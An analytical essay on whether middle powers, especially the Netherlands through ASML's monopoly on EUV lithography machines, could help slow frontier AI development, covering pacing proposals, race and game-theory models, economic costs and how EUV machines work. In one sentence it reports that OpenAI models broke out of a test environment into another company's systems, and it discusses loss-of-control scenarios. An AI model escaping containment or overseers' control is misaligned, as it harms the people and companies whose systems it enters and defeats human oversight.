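# Middle powers and the slowing of frontier AI: Canada, the Netherlands and ASML

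## Middle powers, frontier AI and the companies that make AI chips

Companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, using chips that neither country can make entirely by itself. In 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies and the chief executive of one of the largest called for ways to slow the development of these systems. Most countries have no such company to regulate, but a few of these countries host a firm that chipmakers cannot do without. The clearest case is the Netherlands, where ASML is based. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Canada has well-known AI researchers and diplomatic weight, but no company in a similar position.

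Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Superintelligence is hypothetical AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work. In *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Segal reports that many leaders of AI companies expect "scaling laws" to continue to hold. These are observed patterns in how models improve as developers make them larger and add computing power and data. If the patterns hold, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years, though other researchers doubt this.

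### What counts as a middle power

In international relations, a middle power is a state with more influence than a small power and less than a great one. Many writers also define middle powers by their conduct, such as mediating and favouring multilateral institutions, but scholars have never agreed on a definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that currently hosts no frontier developer and so cannot regulate models at the point of development. Its market, regional influence or regulation still gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate first.

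That definition leaves out machinery, which the Netherlands is known for. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), which argues for national AI strategies in countries outside the top two, counts sixteen countries and the European Union as middle powers. They range from Singapore, third in the world in the ranking it uses, to Vietnam, 58th, with Canada eighth. Segal names the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea. Neither list names the Netherlands separately. For this subject, it works best to define a middle power broadly, as a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the United States or China in AI.

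States that fit this description have very different assets. South Korea makes memory chips and Japan makes chipmaking equipment. India has an enormous market and many engineers. The United Kingdom has the headquarters of Google DeepMind, a frontier developer, but an American company owns it. Canada has researchers and a climate that helps keep data centres cool.

The middle powers all trail the United States and China in AI. By Segal's figures, the United States produced forty notable AI models in 2024, China fifteen and the whole of Europe three. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's clusters of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work), and China had 15 per cent. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI capabilities on its own, though together they might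 keep some freedom of choice.

### What "slowing" AI can mean

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier AI development. People who say they want one can mean anything from mild measures to drastic ones.

Testing before release is the mildest way to slow frontier AI, and it barely counts as one. A government agency or a licensed outside firm examines a finished model for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and the developer releases it if it passes. The delay is short unless the model fails. If the tester can block only public release, the company can still use the model internally, including to build the next one. American officials held models back in the summer of 2026 under few published rules. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), they forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of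 its GPT-5.6 model and split it into restricted tiers.

A waiting period between model generations goes further. It lets a developer finish a model but not use it for research on the next one until a set number of days has passed. AI companies increasingly use their newest model to help design its successor, and the fear is that this loop, known as recursive self-improvement, will run faster than anyone can supervise.

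The wait sets research back by less than its full length, because research continues with the older model. Suppose a new model would let researchers work one and a half times as fast as its predecessor does. In 90 days with the old model, they do what would take 60 days with the new one, so the wait sets them back 30 days. In general, a wait of *W* days sets research back by *W* × (1 − 1/*r*) days, where *r* is the ratio of the new research speed to the old. The rule therefore slows research most when each model is a big improvement on the last, which is also when the rule's advocates most want a slowdown.

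A cap on training compute limits the number of calculations a developer may use to train a model. If scaling laws hold, this restrains capability fairly directly. It is also practical, because large training runs need many chips in buildings that are hard to hide. However, researchers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same amount of computation, so a fixed cap restrains capability less each year unless regulators lower it.

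The most restrictive option is a halt. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, circulated a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines a possible treaty to that end. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, verify each other's compliance and be the first members of an executive council. Other states might join the council later if they had significant power or "specific leverage over AI development". A country like the Netherlands could try to join under that clause.

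### The calls of 2026 from inside the industry

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures that day, and the total passed 1,200 by the next. The signatories warned that their employers might be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter falls below the bottom of the scale because it asks only for the means to use the scale, and not for anyone to slow down yet.

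The letter's weight comes more from who signed it than from how many did. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the text. A count by Andrew Trask, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the signatories at about 4 per cent of staff across Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nearly 10 per cent at Anthropic. The timing also helped, because OpenAI had just disclosed, as Nolan recounts, that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

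Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in two essays that autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argued that pausing AI had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them, but that extra time had since become useful. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Third, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian states.

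The sequel came on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for American legislation, and they cover a good part of the scale:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test frontier models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the government could then block internal training and deployment as well as commercial release.
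- Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A "speed limit" would stop a significantly more capable model from helping to improve its successors until a waiting period had passed. Amodei's suggested length was perhaps 60 to 90 days.
- Legislation would moderate the pace of the whole industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the essay, describes this as a set of capability thresholds: a company could not train or deploy a model that crossed one without matching gains in safety and security.

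The thresholds would have some of the same effects as a compute cap, but they apply to what a model can do rather than how much computation went into it. In the essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can make it safe.

Anthropic itself does much less than Amodei wants the law to require. The company adopted a 14-day waiting period, which on the assumption used above would set it back by less than five days of progress. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes the gap as a sign of the commercial pressure on AI companies. Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals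 training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That may be right, but it also shows how little a company can slow down alone, and why both the letter and the essays call for government action.

They turn first to the American government. Dean Ball, a signatory of the July letter who works at OpenAI, wrote that the United States and China "seem like all you'd need to begin with", and that other countries would follow. Middle powers have a small part in these plans, with one exception that receives little attention. To keep China from overtaking a more cautious American industry, Amodei wants strong export controls on chips and on the equipment that makes them. Much of that equipment comes from Dutch and Japanese firms, so his plan, though written for lawmakers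 in Washington, depends partly on what the Dutch and Japanese governments allow.

### How an AI chip is made, and where

Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designs its chips with specialised software, most of it also from American firms. It then sends the designs to another company's fab, a factory that makes chips. For the most advanced chips, that company is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan.

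The fab builds the chip in layers on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Machines coat the wafer with a film and a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine then prints the circuit pattern with light, other machines etch the pattern into the film and measure the result, and the cycle repeats dozens of times. For the finest layers, the fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only ASML sells these machines. In the previous generation, deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion, which uses a wavelength of 193 nanometres, ASML competes with Nikon of Japan. American and Japanese companies make most of the equipment for the other steps.

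ASML assembles its machines using a network of thousands of suppliers across dozens of countries, according to *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026). The German company Zeiss makes the optics, which in an EUV machine are mirrors, and Trumpf, also German, makes the lasers that drive the light source. An ASML division in San Diego, which grew out of the American firm Cymer, develops and builds the light source.

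The finished processor still needs fast memory beside it to keep it supplied with data. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory, and the American firm Micron makes much of the rest. Server makers then assemble processors and memory into machines, which cloud and AI companies install by the thousand in data centres.

| Stage | Main companies | Host country |
|---|---|---|
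| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence | United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands |
| Key parts for EUV machines | Zeiss, Trumpf; ASML's San Diego division | Germany; United States |
| Other chipmaking equipment | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | United States; Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States |
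| Data centres | Cloud and AI companies | Mostly the United States, then China |

Some of these stages are chokepoints, meaning that they have few suppliers, high barriers to entry and no ready way around them. EUV lithography is one of the clearest examples in the world economy. Siting data centres is not a chokepoint, because a company that Canada turns away can build in Sweden. Chatham House does point out that the cool climates of Canada, Sweden and Finland reduce the energy a data centre needs, and that middle powers can bargain with such advantages.

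Leverage is the ability to change another state's decision because you can withhold something it needs. Chatham House advises middle powers with industrial strengths to specialise, so that dominance in one segment of the AI supply chain gives them leverage, and cites ASML as an example. Casteels, who teaches at a university college in Antwerp, agrees that ASML is a chokepoint but argues that Europe cannot use it freely because the customers, much of the technology and the legal power lie elsewhere. A government that hosts a chokepoint may lack the legal authority to close it, or may find that closing it would do more harm at home than abroad.

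So it is an open question whether hosting a stage of this chain lets a state affect how fast companies develop AI. The state might withhold machines, which would eventually reduce the supply of chips and crudely cap compute for every developer that depends on them. This would work only if it slowed AI development soon enough to matter. Or the state might bargain, offering continued supply in return for rules it could never impose itself, such as a waiting period in American law. For that, Washington or Beijing would have to believe that the state would carry out its threat to withhold the machines.

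## What a country without frontier AI companies gains and loses from a slowdown

A middle power will use its leverage to slow AI only if it expects to benefit. It might not benefit, because its hospitals and companies use American models and some of its exporters depend on the AI boom. The argument that it would still benefit starts from what could happen if the United States and China race to superintelligence.

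### The race model

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) works out what superpowers and middle powers would do if no international agreement prevented the development of dangerous AI. Its central assumption is that once AI takes over the key parts of AI research, every strategically important capability would depend on how good a country's best AI is at improving AI. The country with the best AI would also improve it fastest, so its lead would grow until it had a decisive strategic advantage, meaning it could impose its will on every other actor.

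Both superpowers can foresee this, so both race. The paper expects one of three results, all of them bad for a middle power:

- One superpower wins and dominates the world for good. Middle powers then keep their independence only if the winner lets them, since they have nothing left to bargain or fight with. This applies to the winner's allies too.
- The racing states lose control of their AI, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its say over the future. A middle power suffers this in full, although it built none of the systems and had no part in decisions about their safety.
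- A superpower that sees itself losing attacks the leader's AI programme while it still can, and a major war follows. Alliances could draw many middle powers in. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

A middle power has few ways to stop this by itself. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could delay AI programmes by withholding what they supply, but according to the paper, the superpowers would build their own supply chains in "a handful of years". Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them against dangerous AI development. But the threat would be hard to believe, because nobody could say exactly when a rival's AI development had become dangerous enough to trigger it, and carrying it out would be ruinous for both sides.

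That leaves what the paper calls the Vassal's Wager: allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins. The wager pays off only if the patron develops overwhelming AI first, avoids a war with its rivals, keeps control of its AI and afterwards respects its ally's sovereignty. Even if each of these had an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before it, all four would come true only about 41 per cent of the time. An ally can shift the odds a little, for example by supplying chips, but it decides none of the four. (The same group has drafted a treaty for middle powers that would rather not take this bet.)

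The paper is less definite about what happens if AI progress plateaus before AI can decide a war between superpowers or escape human control, but it lists several dangers without forecasting them in detail. Weaker AI could still produce disruptive weapons, including some that undermine nuclear deterrence. Automation could put very large numbers of people out of work and concentrate power in few hands, and persuasive AI could manipulate voters on a huge scale. Middle powers would be especially exposed to automation because foreign companies would be automating their economies, which would reduce the middle powers' diplomatic leverage. A slowdown would make much less difference on a plateau, though, since progress would already have slowed.

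### Why a bystander has more reason to want a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study when a superpower would choose to pause. Each of two rival states either races or pauses. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. A state that loses safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W*, the winner's advantage, is between 0 and 1. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance that it loses control of its AI, in which case both states suffer a harm *C*. This harm can be greater than 1, because extinction may be much worse than victory is good.

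Whether the superpowers prefer to pause depends on how large they think *C* is. The paper's formulas give two thresholds for equally capable rivals, assuming that the winner takes the whole prize (*W* = 1) and that uncertainty about the technology is at the paper's moderate setting. If *C* is above about 0.8, each state prefers to pause as long as the other does. If *C* is above about 2.2, each prefers to pause even if its rival races. Between these values, each wants to pause only if the other does too. A separate RAND report on the race similarly concludes that states will have reason to speed up until they can coordinate on the basis of a shared understanding of the risks.

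The game has no middle power, but adding one is easy. A middle power cannot win, so it gets 1 − *W* if the superpowers both pause. If they race, it gets 1 − *W* with 85 per cent probability and −*C* with 15 per cent probability. It therefore gains 0.15 × (1 − *W* + *C*) from a mutual pause rather than a race, which is positive for any *C* above zero. Unlike the superpowers, it does not have to weigh safety against a chance of winning.

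However, the only downside to pausing in this game is a lower chance of winning, and the benefits of AI arrive on the same day whether or not anyone pauses. For a real middle power, the main downside of a slowdown is that those benefits arrive later. The game therefore explains why a middle power's interests differ from those of the superpowers, but it doesn't settle whether a middle power should want a slowdown.

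### How much power AI confers

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* leaves out almost everything except AI from the contest between states. Rendall and colleagues consider a race extremely dangerous, but they collect several reasons to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a state's nuclear deterrent, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to copy the leader's advances before the lead matters much. New ideas, even those from a brilliant AI, also have to go through procurement and production before they have any effect.

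It is also uncertain whether a superpower falling behind would start a war. Its leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not damage its rival's programme enough, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. But Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders would be more tempted to strike if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

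These doubts mostly concern domination and war. They reassure a middle power much less about loss of control, which does not require a lead over anyone. A developer could lose control of its AI even if its closest competitor were only a month behind.

Whether a lead lasts depends partly on economics. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, explores this question by simulating two economic blocs that compete over 20 years, using AI that can do any job a human can. One bloc starts with better AI, wider use of it and an advantage in hardware. This head start lasts between three months and two years and then fades. Because nobody knows how strongly AI quality, use and hardware reinforce each other, Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

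In some simulations, imitation gradually erased the lead, while in others a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. This dominance could develop even without AI that improves itself, because a bloc that used AI widely could learn from that use and make its AI better, and a bloc that earned more could buy more hardware. The trailing bloc did best if it acted while the gap was still small, and it could do little once AI had begun to improve itself. The simulations assume that nobody loses control of the AI, and Sytsma treats them as a guide to what is possible, not as forecasts.

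AI might determine which states are powerful, but a middle power cannot count on this or rule it out. If leads in AI build on themselves, a slowdown would help a middle power most early on, when it has the least evidence that it needs one.

### Wages, profits and taxes

A middle power could lose a great deal even if no country gains a decisive advantage. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues in *The Awareness Gap* that such states may lose jobs to AI without getting the income to support the people affected. The United States can tax AI developers much more easily than other countries can.

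In an invented example, a Canadian firm pays an employee $60,000 a year, of which the government takes $24,000 in tax. The firm replaces the employee with an American AI service that costs $15,000 a year. Its yearly profit rises by $45,000, and a 25 per cent tax on that brings in $11,250. The government therefore collects $12,750 less a year and may have an unemployed person to support. The country loses the $15,000 that now goes abroad if the former employee finds no other work, but it gains if they move to a job that produces more than $15,000 of value a year. An American government in the same position could also tax any profit the AI company makes on the $15,000.

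In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), an interview with Tom Reed, Leicht says he expects most treasuries to face a severe revenue crisis as income moves from heavily taxed labour to lightly taxed capital. He would rely mainly on corporate income tax, since firms that need data centres cannot move entirely to a tax haven, but he sees no clean solution. He also thinks a Europe that has fallen far enough behind could not meaningfully resist American demands for land, resources or military bases, even if Europeans were richer than they are today.

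States in this position might try to hold AI back by restricting exports of ASML's machines, which Leicht calls "an appealing desperation move", or by regulating AI so heavily that developers earn less abroad and investors put less money into the next models. Leicht describes such attempts as a danger that better policy would avoid. He advises making labour markets more flexible so that people can move to work that AI does badly.

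A slowdown would meet only some of these states' needs. It would give Canadian employees more time to retrain and the finance ministry more time to change taxes, but it would not move any AI company's profits to Canada.

### What a slowdown would cost

A slowdown also delays the benefits of future models. If AI would eventually raise a country's GDP by 10 per cent, and a slowdown delayed the whole process by two years, the country would lose about two years of that gain, or 20 per cent of one year's GDP. The actual loss would be lower, because companies could still adopt existing models during the slowdown. Some losses would not be financial. If the slowdown delayed a cure by two years, people who died of the disease in that time would not benefit from faster growth later.

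Middle powers might lose more from such a delay than the location of the AI companies suggests. A post published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives two reasons why much of the economic surplus from AI could arise outside the United States:

- AI companies may keep only a small part of the value they help to create. An AI model needs factories, manual labour, human know-how, suppliers and trusted brands before it can produce much, and the owners of these things will take a share. Several AI companies selling similar products would also push each other's prices down.
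- Most of those factories, workers and firms are outside the United States.

In the example above, competition might cut the price of the AI service from $15,000 to $5,000, and the Canadian firm would keep the difference. On this view, a middle power that slows AI mainly postpones its own income.

The surplus argument depends on continued access to the best models and on factories and human skills remaining scarce. Forethought's post offers it as a hope, and warns that by default superintelligence could make the United States economically dominant, perhaps with 99 per cent of world GDP. If a country keeps its access, the argument is fairly convincing for AI somewhat better than today's, which would still need much human help. It is much weaker for a superintelligence that could design and run its own factories, which is the case where, under the race model, middle powers have most to fear.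 Much of the disagreement about slowing AI is about which of these two kinds of AI to expect.

Forethought's post suggests that middle powers should demand a slowdown if the United States is heading for total dominance. According to the post, Washington might refuse, because a pause has large downsides if the risk of losing control is low. The post also calls a pause a stopgap, since someone will eventually build superintelligence anyway.

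In Reed's interview, Leicht argues that an equal slowdown in the United States and China would hurt the United States more, because it is betting on advanced AI while China is catching up in chipmaking and in putting AI to use. A middle power that relies on American protection would have to count this as a loss, though one that mainly fears American dominance might see it as a gain.

### The other strategies on offer

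Most advice to middle powers is about improving their position in an AI economy that grows at full speed. The most common suggestion is to get guaranteed access to American models. In *A Roadmap for AI Middle Powers*, Leicht argued that a country needs to contribute something of strategic value to give a great power a reason to share. In the interview, he suggests building data centres for American AI companies in return for a promise that any model sold in the United States will also be sold in the host country. He would make these deals with the companies rather than with Washington, because the companies would then have investments to protect and would lobby against any attempt to cut off their foreign customers.

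Countries that rely on American AI models can lose access to them. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman, 2026) describes how the US government used export controls in June 2026 to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for general use. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not separate its users quickly enough, so it cut off access for everyone. One suspected trigger was that the company had shared a powerful model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission.

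European and Canadian leaders were alarmed, Martindale (2026) reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Full access returned on 30 June, after about two weeks, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies had regained access to Mythos the week before.

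The episode is a bad sign for Leicht's plan, because Anthropic had a strong commercial incentive to keep serving foreigners and obeyed the ban anyway. The ban also affected American users, which probably helped to end it. If the government and the companies find a way to exclude only foreigners, the next ban could last longer. Forethought's suggestions for making promises of access binding show how difficult the problem is. Middle powers could threaten to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, or insist on "kill switches" to destroy American data centres if Washington broke its word.

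Alignment with a superpower goes further, since the state accepts dependence and tries to get good terms for it. Chatham House gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which used its capital and energy to obtain advanced models and investment as the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. Few middle powers have as much to offer. Chatham House also warns that an aligned country has few options if its patron's priorities change, and may have to adopt standards and values that its own public dislikes. This is the Vassal's Wager on a smaller scale. *White flag festival*, a scenario by the Dutch foreign-policy institute Clingendael, describes a possible outcome in which countries "either work for and obey America or China".

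"Sovereign AI" is a looser term, which Chatham House uses for any strategy that lets a country influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests. A moderate version combines suppliers, as Japan does with American cloud services and chips and its own Japanese-language models. The most ambitious version is to build a frontier model. Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies could do this for about $500 billion over four years, and that each six months of delay would add roughly $100 billion. Such a group could afford the $500 billion, which is about 0.6 per cent of the European Union's GDP in each of the four years. But the project would need some 3 million of Nvidia's advanced chips and, at first, American coding tools, and the US government could withhold both. Leicht thinks the project probably will not happen. Canada's version of sovereign AI is much more modest.

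The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* favours specialisation over self-sufficiency, because a country that tries to make everything itself has fewer chances to gain influence over others. But a specialist's position is hard to keep. If allied factories do not keep up, Leicht expects the United States to start making at home what it now has to buy abroad. He also worries that foreign investors will buy the most valuable manufacturers before governments realise how important they are. Chatham House makes a similar point about Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind for over $500 million, which looked like a success for Britain at the time.

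These strategies are easier to pursue than slowing AI because they cost less and do not require the superpowers to give up their ambitions. They address a middle power's share of income and influence, but do little about the danger of a superpower losing control of its AI. They could make that danger more immediate by adding chips, data centres and money to the race.

A country can combine several strategies, but it cannot use the same leverage for all of them. If the Netherlands promises reliable deliveries of ASML's machines in exchange for access to American models, it can no longer threaten to stop those deliveries unless the United States slows AI development. Specialisation also reduces a country's interest in a slowdown, because the more it earns from supplying the AI boom, the more a slowdown will cost it.

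### A break-even example

The numbers in this example are invented and serve only to show how the costs and benefits compare. Suppose a two-year slowdown costs a middle power 1 per cent of its GDP each year, or 2 per cent in total. Suppose the outcome it fears, such as domination by a foreign power, would cost it 500 per cent of one year's GDP, equivalent to losing a tenth of its income every year for 50 years. The slowdown's benefits then exceed its cost if it makes that outcome more than 0.4 percentage points less likely (2 ÷ 500).

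A country that hosts a key firm gives up more if it stops the firm's exports to bring about the slowdown. If those exports are worth 3 per cent of GDP a year, the country gives up 4 per cent a year and 8 per cent in total. It breaks even if the slowdown lowers the probability of the feared loss by 8 ÷ 500, or 1.6 percentage points. In general, the break-even point is the total cost divided by the size of the feared loss.

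Both figures look small. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing, based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Measured against that, the ordinary middle power needs the slowdown to remove about a fortieth of the risk and the host about a ninth. But the example leaves out several things that could raise the cost, and modest assumptions about them change the result considerably:

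| Case | Total cost (% of one year's GDP) | Break-even fall in the risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary middle power | 2 | 0.4 |
| The same, if the delayed AI would have added 10% to GDP | 20 | 4.0 |
| Host of a key firm | 8 | 1.6 |
| Host, with retaliation that costs 2% of GDP a year | 12 | 2.4 |
| Host, with a one-in-four chance that the slowdown happens | 6.5 (expected) | 5.2 |
| Host, if its exports take ten more years to return | 38 | 7.6 |

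Leicht mentions tariffs, an end to intelligence sharing and a ban on chip exports as possible forms of retaliation, though the United States could also take any of these steps over an unrelated dispute. The host loses its exports whether or not the slowdown succeeds, but AI's benefits are delayed only if it does. The last row matters most if the superpowers react by building their own supply chains, because the host would then permanently lose customers and the leverage it was using.

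Some other omissions make a slowdown look less beneficial than it would be. Part of what a firm like ASML earns from exports goes to foreign suppliers, so losing exports worth 3 per cent of GDP costs the country less than 3 per cent of its income. And 500 per cent of GDP is far too low an estimate of the loss from human extinction.

The estimated fall in risk is the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody can measure a change of 0.4 or even 5 percentage points in the chance of something that has never happened. If a slowdown only postponed the danger by two years, and nobody used the time to make AI safer, it might not reduce the risk. It could even increase the risk by letting a less careful developer catch up.

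The example also shows why a host might refuse to act even when every country, including the host, would like AI to slow down. Suppose there are ten middle powers of equal size, and only the one that hosts the key firm can bring about a slowdown. The slowdown would make the feared outcome one percentage point less likely, which is worth 5 per cent of a year's GDP to each country. It would cost the host 8 per cent of GDP and the others 2 per cent each, so the host would lose 3 per cent on balance while each of the others would gain 3 per cent. The ten countries together would gain 24 per cent of one member's GDP, but the host would be better off not acting.

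Economists call this a free-rider problem. Everyone benefits, whether or not they help to pay, while much of the cost falls on one country. The other nine could solve it by each giving the host a third of one per cent of a year's GDP, which would be enough to cover its loss. But each of the nine would get the same slowdown if the other eight paid, so each has a reason to hold back its share. The host would want the money, or a very firm promise of it, before it stopped any shipments.

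## Why ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines

A threat to stop shipments works only if the buyer cannot get the same machines elsewhere. No other company sells EUV machines today, so a fab that lost access to ASML's could not replace them. How long this lasts depends on how hard the machines are to build and how much progress China and the United States have made on alternatives.

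### How an EUV machine works

The most advanced EUV machines are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), an investigation of China's attempt to copy them. Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a study of ASML's diplomatic value by a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, describes the main steps. With a few details added, they are:

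1. A nozzle shoots droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber, about 50,000 every second.
2. A laser hits each droplet twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second heats it to about 220,000 degrees Celsius. The tin becomes a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles, which gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.
3. A curved mirror collects this light and sends it on to other mirrors. The machine cannot use lenses, because glass absorbs EUV light. Air absorbs it too, so the light has to travel through a vacuum.
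4. The light reflects off the mask, a mirror that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip.
5. More mirrors shrink the pattern to a quarter of its size and project it onto the wafer, where the light changes the light-sensitive coating.
6. The wafer lies on a moving stage. The stage moves in step with the mask while the light scans one area, then shifts to the next area, until the pattern covers the wafer.

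The stage has to be extremely accurate because each layer must line up with the layers below it. TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm, puts the alignment error of ASML's current standard model, the NXE:3800E, at 0.9 nanometres, the width of a few atoms.

Zeiss takes months to make each mirror, which it coats with many layers, each only nanometres thick. Each mirror still absorbs about 30 per cent of the light that reaches it, so only about 3 per cent is left after ten reflections (0.7¹⁰). A weak light source therefore slows each exposure, so the fab prints fewer wafers. Hummler, the lead engineer for the last three generations of ASML's light source, says the NXE:3800E's source produces more than 500 watts. The extra power lets the machine print 60 more wafers an hour.

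### Why a shorter wavelength allows smaller features

Light spreads out when it meets a fine pattern, and the finer the pattern, the more it spreads. The optics have to gather enough of this light to reproduce the pattern on the wafer. Light with a shorter wavelength spreads less, so the same optics can print finer details. Engineers estimate the limit with a simple formula:

smallest feature = *k* × wavelength ÷ *NA*

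*NA*, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor *k* covers everything else in the process, such as the mask and the coating, and cannot fall below 0.25 for regular lines printed in one exposure. With a *k* of 0.3, which is demanding but realistic, the formula gives these results:

| Machine | Wavelength (nm) | *NA* | Smallest feature (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
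| DUV immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 43 |
| EUV, low *NA* (the standard version) | 13.5 | 0.33 | 12 |
| EUV, high *NA* (newer and more expensive) | 13.5 | 0.55 | 7 |

DUV immersion has a much higher *NA* because a film of water between the last lens and the wafer helps the machine use light from wider angles. The higher *NA* makes up for only part of the difference in wavelength.

The sizes in the table are widths of printed lines. A name such as "7-nanometre chip" refers to a generation of technology, and no part of the chip needs to measure 7 nanometres. According to Dylan, DUV immersion covers the 40-nanometre to 7-nanometre generations, and EUV covers 5 nanometres and below.

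ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) puts the limit for a single DUV immersion exposure at the 28-nanometre generation. To get down to 7 nanometres, fabs split a pattern that is too fine for one exposure into several coarser ones and print them one after another, each slightly offset from the last. Chinese fabs have to make their best chips this way because export controls prevent them from buying EUV machines.

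Repeated exposures take more machine time and more etching, and each one can misalign the pattern. As an invented example, suppose that ten layers of a chip each need either one EUV exposure or four DUV exposures, and that every exposure ruins 1 per cent of the chips. About 90 per cent of the chips survive the ten EUV exposures, while about 67 per cent survive the forty DUV exposures. The DUV fab therefore does four times as many exposures and ends up with a quarter fewer good chips, or about a fifth as many per exposure. The example shows why a government that wants advanced chips badly enough can get some without EUV, but a company that competes on price would prefer to use EUV.

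### How ASML became the only supplier

ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture involving the Dutch electronics company Philips. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs helped set it up, and government subsidies covered about half of its research budget in the early years. However, the basic research on EUV was largely American.

In Dylan's account, the decisive events took place between 1996 and 2001. In 1996 the US Congress cut the Department of Energy's funding for EUV research, and the American chipmaker Intel created a consortium, EUV-LLC, to continue the work. ASML began investing in EUV at about the same time, and in 1998 it formed a European consortium with Zeiss. The two consortia merged in 1999. Intel supported the merger because it wanted more than one company to be able to build the future machines.

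Nikon and Canon, the Japanese lithography companies, would have been obvious partners, but tensions between the United States and Japan kept them out of the consortium. That left ASML and Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company and already a member, both of which had licences to use the consortium's technology. Two years later ASML bought Silicon Valley Group and became the only lithography company with access to the American patents, although Intel had planned for a broader choice of suppliers.

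Japan tried for years to develop EUV machines, but its companies could not sustain the investment, and the country lost technology it had supported with public money for ten years, according to *Today and Future of High Power EUV Source* (Mizoguchi, 2025). Gigaphoton, a subsidiary of the machinery maker Komatsu, kept developing a light source and reached 330 watts with government help. But it had nobody to sell to, because ASML had bought its competitor, Cymer, in 2013 and the Japanese lithography companies had left the EUV market. Gigaphoton closed its development site in 2022 and gave part of the laser system to Kyushu University.

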